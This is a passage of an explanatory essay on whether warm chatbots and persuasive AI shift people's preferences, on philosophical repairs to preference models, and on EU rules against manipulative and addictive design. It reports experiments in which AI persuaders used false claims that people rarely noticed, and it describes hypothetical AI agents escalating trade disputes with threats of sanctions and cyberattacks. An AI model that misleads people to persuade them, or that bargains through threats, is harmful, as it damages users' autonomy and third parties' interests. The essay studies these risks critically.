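The wish for future companionship is the best evidence here of a preference shift. The first trial measured it before and after the month and adjusted for people's starting levels. In a second trial, with 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the warm versions had no clear effect on this wish a month later, so the shift seems to take repeated use.

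But the comparison is between warm and cold versions, so part of the gap may come from cold versions putting people off. People who talked to the AI for a month reported more interest in AI companionship than people who talked to it once, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned them to the two trials. Participants may also have learned what talking to an AI is like, in which case their beliefs changed more than their underlying wishes. And they reported an intention to seek out a companion, which isn't the same as doing so after the trial.

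Participants' behaviour also provides some evidence. At the end, they could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Saying goodbye was much more common after a month than after one conversation. But on average, people were no more likely to do it with the warm versions than with the cold ones.

The trial found no clear effect of the warm versions on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, so the personal conversations may just have helped less than the political ones. Letting the AI remember earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes.

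These findings suggest a problem with training chatbots on ratings of single conversations, because the advantage of warm chatbots over cold ones in people's ratings is largest when people first meet them. The effects were strongest for a moderately warm version, which people liked more than the warmest one. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was about halfway between unmodified Llama and the moderately warm version.

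### Persuasion and donations

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI-generated content could be as effective as human-written content in experiments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, have since found that AI can be considerably more effective. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 and discussed it by text with a human or an AI trying to persuade them. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

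| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them had another eight hours to practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still did 4.1 points worse than the AI.

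The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to replies as short and slow as the debaters', it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

False claims seemed to work about as well as true ones, and people were very bad at noticing when a persuader had made things up. Some of this influence therefore worked by giving people false beliefs, which is closer to manipulation than to honest argument. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders.

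A change of opinion on a policy may reflect only new beliefs, like the switch to fluoride toothpaste. The changes also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

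The researchers also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate to charity. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

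This change in behaviour cost participants money, though only a little. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave them a new chance to donate and found no detectable effect of either the AI or the canvassers. If the first conversation had given people a strong and lasting wish to give to the charity, it should have shown up then. But participants had only one such conversation, and the experiment didn't test what would happen if a chatbot returned to the subject every week.

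## Can preferences represent these vulnerabilities?

Nina watches short videos for three hours most evenings. She says she would like to stop after an hour, but she hardly ever does. An economist who infers preferences from choices would record that she prefers three hours to one.

Very different explanations fit that record. Nina may love the videos and complain about them only because her friends complain. She may plan every morning to stop early and change her mind every night. She may stay because everyone she knows is on the app, or because it has gradually changed what she enjoys.

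*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that using preferences to design AI systems and institutions has a basic flaw. The models it criticises require a person's ranking of options to be mathematically consistent but include nothing about where the ranking came from or what justifies it. They therefore don't distinguish considered values from impulse purchases, social pressure or addiction. Someone who puts a career ahead of relationships is represented the same way whether they are ambitious or giving in to other people's expectations. A company that profits from a compulsion can then claim to be giving people what they want.

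More information is lost as it passes between institutions. In one example, a user wants meaningful connection, which a recommender system records as engagement. The company reports it as daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue.

A ranking also leaves out the reasons people give when they argue. Suppose one group ranks free speech above content moderation because open debate helps people find the truth, and another ranks them the other way round to protect people's dignity. The two groups could discuss these reasons and perhaps change their minds. Their rankings show only that they disagree, as they might about ice cream flavors. Similarly, when a society turns against slavery, a record of its preferences shows that they changed but not why the change is an improvement.

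### Ranking whole situations

A defender of preferences can reply that the economist described Nina's options too crudely. Instead of having her rank one hour against three, he could have her rank situations of the form (x, M, h), where x is what she does, M is the menu of things she could have done, and h is everything that led up to the choice. Nina can then prefer an hour of videos on a phone that locks itself to an hour on a phone she has to put down herself. She can also prefer coming to like jazz by hearing it to coming to like it through hidden persuasion. Gul and Pesendorfer's model of temptation already uses preferences over menus.

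Models with these richer preferences also make predictions. Whether Nina would pay for a lock, and on which evenings, can help show whether she struggles with temptation, has present bias, is staying for her friends or is content, even though these explanations look identical in a record of her evenings. The charge therefore fails against preference models in general.

But a richer ranking is much harder to learn. If Nina has ten ways to spend an evening, there are 45 pairs to compare. Those ten activities make 1,023 possible menus and 522,753 pairs of menus, even before we consider her history. Gul and Pesendorfer need only two numbers for each activity, because they assume that temptation works in a particular way. That assumption, rather than the ranking, explains her behaviour, since she would rank the menus the same way if she simply liked how a locked phone looks.

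Some explanations of a person's choices can't be told apart by observing those choices. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a formal proof that nobody can learn both what a person wants and how rational they are from their behaviour without making assumptions about what is rational or good for them. For example, someone who always picks what he likes most behaves exactly like someone with the opposite tastes who always picks what he likes least. We dismiss the second description only because of what we believe about people.

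The defence is also a little too permissive. Gustafsson objected that if any detail can make two outcomes different, no series of choices is inconsistent. By the same method, we could say that Nina most prefers to watch three hours of videos and then complain about them, which would fit everything she does. So we can represent her vulnerability with preferences if we describe the options finely enough, and we can explain it with a psychological theory. But to call it a weakness that somebody is exploiting, we also have to decide which of her preferences should count.

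### Laundered preferences

Kreitner's *Anti-preferences* distinguishes two problems for a preference-based theory of welfare. A person's choices may not reflect her preferences, and satisfying her preferences may not make her better off. He illustrates the second with a diner who orders chicken and gets steak by mistake. The steak is the best meal she has had in years, but on a strict preference view the waiter has made her worse off. Either problem could arise in Nina's case.

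One way to close the second gap is to replace people's actual preferences with idealised ones, a process theorists call laundering. In John Harsanyi's influential version, a person's true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi also excluded preferences based on malice, envy or sadism when judging what is best for society. That would stop Alice's pleasure in destroying Bob's money from counting as a benefit, but it wouldn't stop her from threatening him.

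More information would do little to change Nina's preferences, because she can already see on her phone how long she spends on the app. Her state of mind matters more. At breakfast, when she is calm, she prefers one hour, but at ten at night, tired from work, she prefers three. Harsanyi's test selects one hour only if we have already decided that breakfast is the better time to judge. Franklin and colleagues point out that some people may feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

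Even if we accept the idealised Nina's preferences, they may be a poor guide for the real one. A perfectly calm Nina could keep the app and watch it for an hour, while the real Nina might need to delete it.

### Leaving out suspect choices

In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge what is better for a person without guessing what she would want under ideal conditions. Economists using it record each of her choices and the conditions in which she made it, such as the time of day or which option was the default. One option counts as unambiguously better for her than another if she never picks the second when the first is available.

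This standard can't produce a cycle, even for the car buyer who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When all three cars are available, he has to pick one. If he picks A, C isn't unambiguously better than A, because he picked A when he could have had C. Picking B or C rules out a cycle in the same way.

Nina's complaints don't count on this standard because they aren't choices. If she has never tried to limit herself, the only evidence is her three-hour evenings. If she sets a one-hour limit every Sunday and removes it every night, she chooses one hour at some times and three hours at others, with both available each time, so neither is unambiguously better. The standard may still rule out other options. If she never watches for six hours when she could stop after three, three hours is better for her than six by this standard.

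To say more, economists have to leave out some of her choices. Bernheim and Rangel would do this if evidence from psychology or neuroscience showed that a person had misunderstood her options or processed information about them wrongly. An addict responding to a cue might qualify, but Nina may fully understand her evening options. If we leave out her evening choices, one hour is better, and if we leave out her Sunday choices, three hours is better. Someone could defend leaving out the Sunday choices by saying that on Sundays she forgets how tired she is after work.

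This repair adds less to what people choose than the others considered here. It leaves the question open when their choices conflict, which seems honest, but a developer still has to decide whether the next video plays automatically.

### Preferences about preferences

A third repair is to count meta-preferences. Nina's complaint expresses one, since she would rather want less of the app. Franklin and colleagues argue that any ethical theory of preference change needs meta-preferences, and that idealised preferences depend on them too. Anyone who says that Nina's informed and unhurried judgements should guide her life has a preference about which preferences to follow.

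The standard now comes from Nina herself, which makes it less paternalistic than an economist's idea of rationality. But we still need to decide how much weight to give it. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If Nina has only a weak wish to scroll less, three hours of scrolling may be fine. People may also misreport their wishes, or give different answers when a question is worded differently.

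Meta-preferences can be influenced too. Suppose the app starts showing Nina cheerful videos about how everyone deserves some time to themselves, and she stops feeling bad about her evenings. Her preferences and meta-preferences now agree, and neither would show that anything had gone wrong.

For this reason, Franklin and colleagues add preferences about how preferences form. Nina may accept changes that come from reading, practice or an argument with a friend, but object to an app that changes her in ways she can't notice. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that changing people's preferences by unconscious methods interferes with their autonomy, because they can't correctly understand why they have the new preferences. On this account, manipulation and induced addiction are unacceptable, while learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are fine.

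This handles the cheerful videos well if Nina had objected to such methods beforehand and we know how the app influenced her. If we only see a contented user, we have to reconstruct how the app influenced her, and we face the same difficulties as researchers who try to separate preference shifts from new beliefs.

### Preferences that adapt to deprivation

People can also come to want less without anyone trying to influence them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed people who unconsciously stop wanting things because they can't have them, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster contrasted this with deliberately learning to be content with what one has.

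The economist Amartya Sen raised a related objection to measuring welfare by satisfied desires. People who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to expect little and take pleasure in small things. If we judge by whether their desires are satisfied, they may seem to be doing quite well. Sen argued for looking instead at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can get enough to eat or take part in public life.

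Nina still complains, so her preferences haven't fully adapted. Her flatmate might be a better example of adaptation. He used to want evenings out, gave up on them when he took a job with late shifts, and now says that videos are all he needs. His choices match his judgement, so a test based on meta-preferences wouldn't find a problem. On Elster's account, we would examine how he stopped wanting to go out, and on Sen's, what else he could do after work.

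Sen's approach is also useful for Nina. If she has no money and no friends nearby, limiting her to an hour might only give her two more hours with nothing to do. But someone has to choose which abilities matter, and they can't base that choice on the desires that Sen distrusts.

Edelman and colleagues object that the usual repairs to preference models rely on an outside standard, because terms like "full information" or "suspect conditions" mean nothing without some view of what is good for people. They add that these repairs only remove bad preferences and don't help anyone represent shared norms or reason about what to value.

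### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues propose replacing plain rankings with "thick models of value", which would represent what someone values along with some of the reasons, social practices and other values that give it meaning. A model might record that a person cares about honesty because it makes trust possible, or about her health because she wants to be there for her children.

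They describe four ways to decide what such a model should contain, which designers can combine:

- **Format:** a value must be part of living well, and not merely a means to something else. Acquiring wealth wouldn't count.
- **Practice:** a value or norm must have a suitable connection to real life. For example, a community must actually accept the norm, or people must have developed the value by dealing with moral situations.
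- **Fitness:** it must serve some basic purpose, such as helping people with different interests live together.
- **Improvement:** it must be better than the value or norm it replaces, perhaps because it corrects an omission or explains how to balance two older values.

The fourth could distinguish the end of slavery from an arbitrary change. It could also distinguish a woman who comes to value rest after thinking about her life from one whose feed has worn down her interest in everything else.

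Their most developed example is moral graph elicitation, a method in which a language model interviewed people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. The model asked people what they would pay attention to when choosing a good response, rather than asking for their preferences, which might have split them into two camps, or their principles, which might have produced slogans. Some people who initially wanted to quote the Bible at her ended up caring about whether she could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience.

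Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by following one of these values instead of another in a given situation. The researchers combined the judgements into a graph and used it to find the values that people considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. However, people can find a process fair without its results being good for them. Oliver Klingefjord, who led that work, also co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*.

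Edelman and colleagues imagine an assistant that finds out what an individual user means by "healthy living". She may care more about enjoying physical activity than about improving her blood test results. A similar assistant might learn that Nina opens the app to hear from her sister and to rest. It could then suggest calling her sister and going to bed, and the case for doing so wouldn't depend on whether her Sunday or evening preferences should take priority.

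They also suggest that an intermediary could negotiate for thousands of users and pay an AI company according to how much the company improves their lives. This would give the company a reason to help Nina stop scrolling, but only if the intermediary can measure how much she benefits. If it relied on her reports, the company could also earn more by changing how she judged her evenings. Training an AI system on its users' final preferences has the same problem.

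Another option is to write people's values down in ordinary language, as AI companies do in the documents that guide their models. Edelman and colleagues think this is too loose. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to "be helpful" could support giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas without solving the problems. They also worry that people will submit political slogans instead of values. But they give no direct comparison showing that a structured model handles such cases more reliably than a good written explanation.

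They say openly that thick models are "still mostly theoretical" and have few existing implementations.

### Standards for a role

Some of the same researchers had earlier suggested relying less on what an individual user wants. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences do not capture the content of human values, and that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility. Expected-utility theory also does not specify which preferences are acceptable. They propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

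A barman can know he should stop serving a drunk customer without a theory of the customer's true preferences. Likewise, an assistant could follow a rule against keeping users talking after they say they want to leave. This rule would help Nina even if nobody could decide which of her preferences were authentic. It would help her flatmate less, because he never says he wants to leave.

It is difficult to agree on an AI system's role. A company that sells an AI companion may say that the companion's job is to keep people company for as long as they like. If companies, users and parents must negotiate the standards, the party that would lose least without an agreement will have an advantage.

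### Negotiation between AI agents

Edelman and colleagues expect agents that only pursue individual preferences to be bad at cooperating. They imagine AI agents escalating minor trade disputes into threats of sanctions and cyberattacks because threats work to their advantage. To avoid this, they suggest that agents make value-based commitments to each other. A value can cover many unforeseen situations, so an agent that has committed to dealing fairly wouldn't need to list everything it might do. The agents would also judge a proposed agreement by whether they could justify it to everyone involved.

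Alice would struggle to justify charging Bob $4,750 for not destroying his savings. An agent that had to give reasons could say that the money was Bob's. The moral and boundary tests for threats also relied on that fact.

But Alice's agent could claim to value fairness and then make the threat anyway. Edelman and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with how to prove that value-based commitments lead to cooperation. Bob would need evidence that her agent was bound by its values. Sincere agents could also disagree about fairness, like the two drivers who each refused to give way. Shared reasoning might settle some of these disputes, but nobody has yet shown that it would do so more reliably than a bargaining rule like the ROSE value.

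### Who decides what counts as a value

The strongest argument for ordinary preferences is that they leave people in charge of their own lives. Kreitner explains that they let economists take account of each person's idea of a good life without choosing between those ideas. A thick model requires someone to separate values from tastes, fads and addictions. Nina may just find the videos funny, and she could reasonably resent an assistant that gave this less weight than her wish to call her sister.

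Edelman and colleagues reply that they restrict only the form of a value, much as grammar restricts the form of a sentence but not its content. This is partly convincing, because their interviews can record both religious and secular values. But some restrictions do affect content. A man who grew up poor may care about having money in the bank as part of feeling safe, and a rule that excludes wealth because it is only a means to other ends could misrepresent him. Whoever writes the rule, or trains the model that conducts the interviews, therefore has some power over which values are recorded.

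Ordinary preference models require such decisions too. Edelman and colleagues note that researchers could ask about infinitely many comparisons, so they have to choose a few. To find out whether someone values integrity, they must already know that questions about promises and awkward truths are relevant. The designers of an app that counts clicks have also decided what matters about Nina, perhaps without anyone noticing. The case for thick models is stronger if their designers publish these decisions and users can correct them.

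Kreitner instead suggests using several theories of welfare and giving each more weight where it works best. He argues that even a successful preference model can hide important questions. For example, economists can study what workers want from employers without asking how a society organised around wage labour shapes people's lives. Nina's preferences are probably a good enough guide to which colour of phone she should buy, but to assess her evenings we might also want to know how she feels and what else she is able to do. Kreitner admits that it is hard to say how much weight each theory should get in a given context.

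Richer descriptions also create new ways to manipulate people. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation with an AI model, it is hard to tell which preferences a user brought to it and which the model suggested. They raise this as a problem for values written as text, but an interview about what someone would pay attention to has the same weakness. A company that knew why Nina opens the app could also use this against her by sending a notification that her sister is waiting to hear from her.

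People could also misreport their values. A participant who wants her side to win can claim that its values are wiser, whether or not she believes it. Gibbard's theorem covers procedures with any form of ballot, so asking about values instead of rankings isn't enough to avoid it. Asking for reasons may make lying harder, but it doesn't remove the incentive to lie.

### What the AI Act prohibits

A law can avoid much of this by prohibiting particular practices. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if the techniques materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit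 vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation, if they distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm.

The 2021 draft that Franklin and colleagues quote covered subliminal techniques that caused physical or psychological harm. The final text is broader, and it applies whether distorting people's behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect. A regulator therefore doesn't have to prove that a company meant to manipulate anyone through its recommendations, though the technique must still be of a kind the text covers.

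Nina would probably get little help from the law. She can see that one video follows another, so the technique may not be subliminal or deceptive. A liking for short videos isn't one of the listed vulnerabilities, and two lost hours an evening might not amount to significant harm. She would have a better case if an AI system had detected when she was most depressed and used this to keep her awake. Even then, a regulator would have to show what she would otherwise have decided, so applying the law requires a baseline too.

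These prohibitions have applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, national authorities have been able to impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

In July 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram may break a different law, the Digital Services Act, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*.

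### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would deal with Nina's problem more directly. In September, it had proposed the KIDS Act to protect minors online. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

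The proposal would ban ten deceptive designs, including fake notifications and needlessly complicated ways to refuse. For addictive features, it would mostly require services to let users turn them off. National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* explains that this duty would apply to services whose design foreseeably encourages "compulsive or excessive use". Users would be able to turn off autoplay, endless content, rewards for using the service at set intervals, notifications unrelated to their own activity, and features that simulate personal relationships, which could include some of what makes people reluctant to end a conversation with a warm chatbot.

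A company that failed to provide the switch would be acting unfairly even if nobody showed that it had distorted a consumer's decision, so regulators wouldn't have to work out what Nina really wanted. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. Companies therefore can't argue that consumer law is irrelevant to someone who only watches.

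However, the proposal doesn't define "compulsive" or "excessive", so regulators and courts would still need a standard for how much use is too much. The National Law Review suggests that a company's own data may settle many cases. A company that tested and refined a feature to increase the time people spend will find it hard to say that it couldn't foresee the effect.

How much the switch would help Nina depends on why she scrolls. If notifications trigger her evening scrolling, turning them off could help a lot. If she is naive about her present bias, she may always intend to use the switch tomorrow, like the gym members who put off cancelling. If she is tempted, she can turn autoplay back on when she gets home. If she scrolls because of her friends, she will probably continue.

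These features could instead be off unless people asked for them. The Commission considered this for everyone and rejected it, partly because it worried about disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for European Digital Rights, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, criticises that decision in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. She notes that 58% of the consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted the features to be opt-in. Those respondents already favoured regulation, so the figure is weak evidence of what the public as a whole wants. Some members of the European Parliament have made the same objection, and one called the opt-out a "historic mistake", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*.

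Having the features off by default seems the better rule for people like Nina. Someone who likes autoplay can turn it on once with little effort, whereas someone with present bias may never get round to turning it off. This default would also be less paternalistic than a ban, because everyone could still use the features. It would help less with people who turn a feature on in a moment of temptation and never turn it off.

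The proposal would also extend the definition of vulnerability beyond age, disability and credulity to any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. But Domínguez de Olazábal stresses that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how people respond to commercial pressure, and being tired after work may not be grave enough to meet the test.

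The Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) reports that neither the Parliament nor the member states' governments had taken a position when the Commission published the proposal, and that the law would apply only 12 months after entering into force. The Parliament and the governments will have to clarify how the off switch relates to the proposal's general ban on manipulative interfaces. Domínguez de Olazábal worries that a company could otherwise use the switch as a defence, even if the feature it turns off is manipulative.
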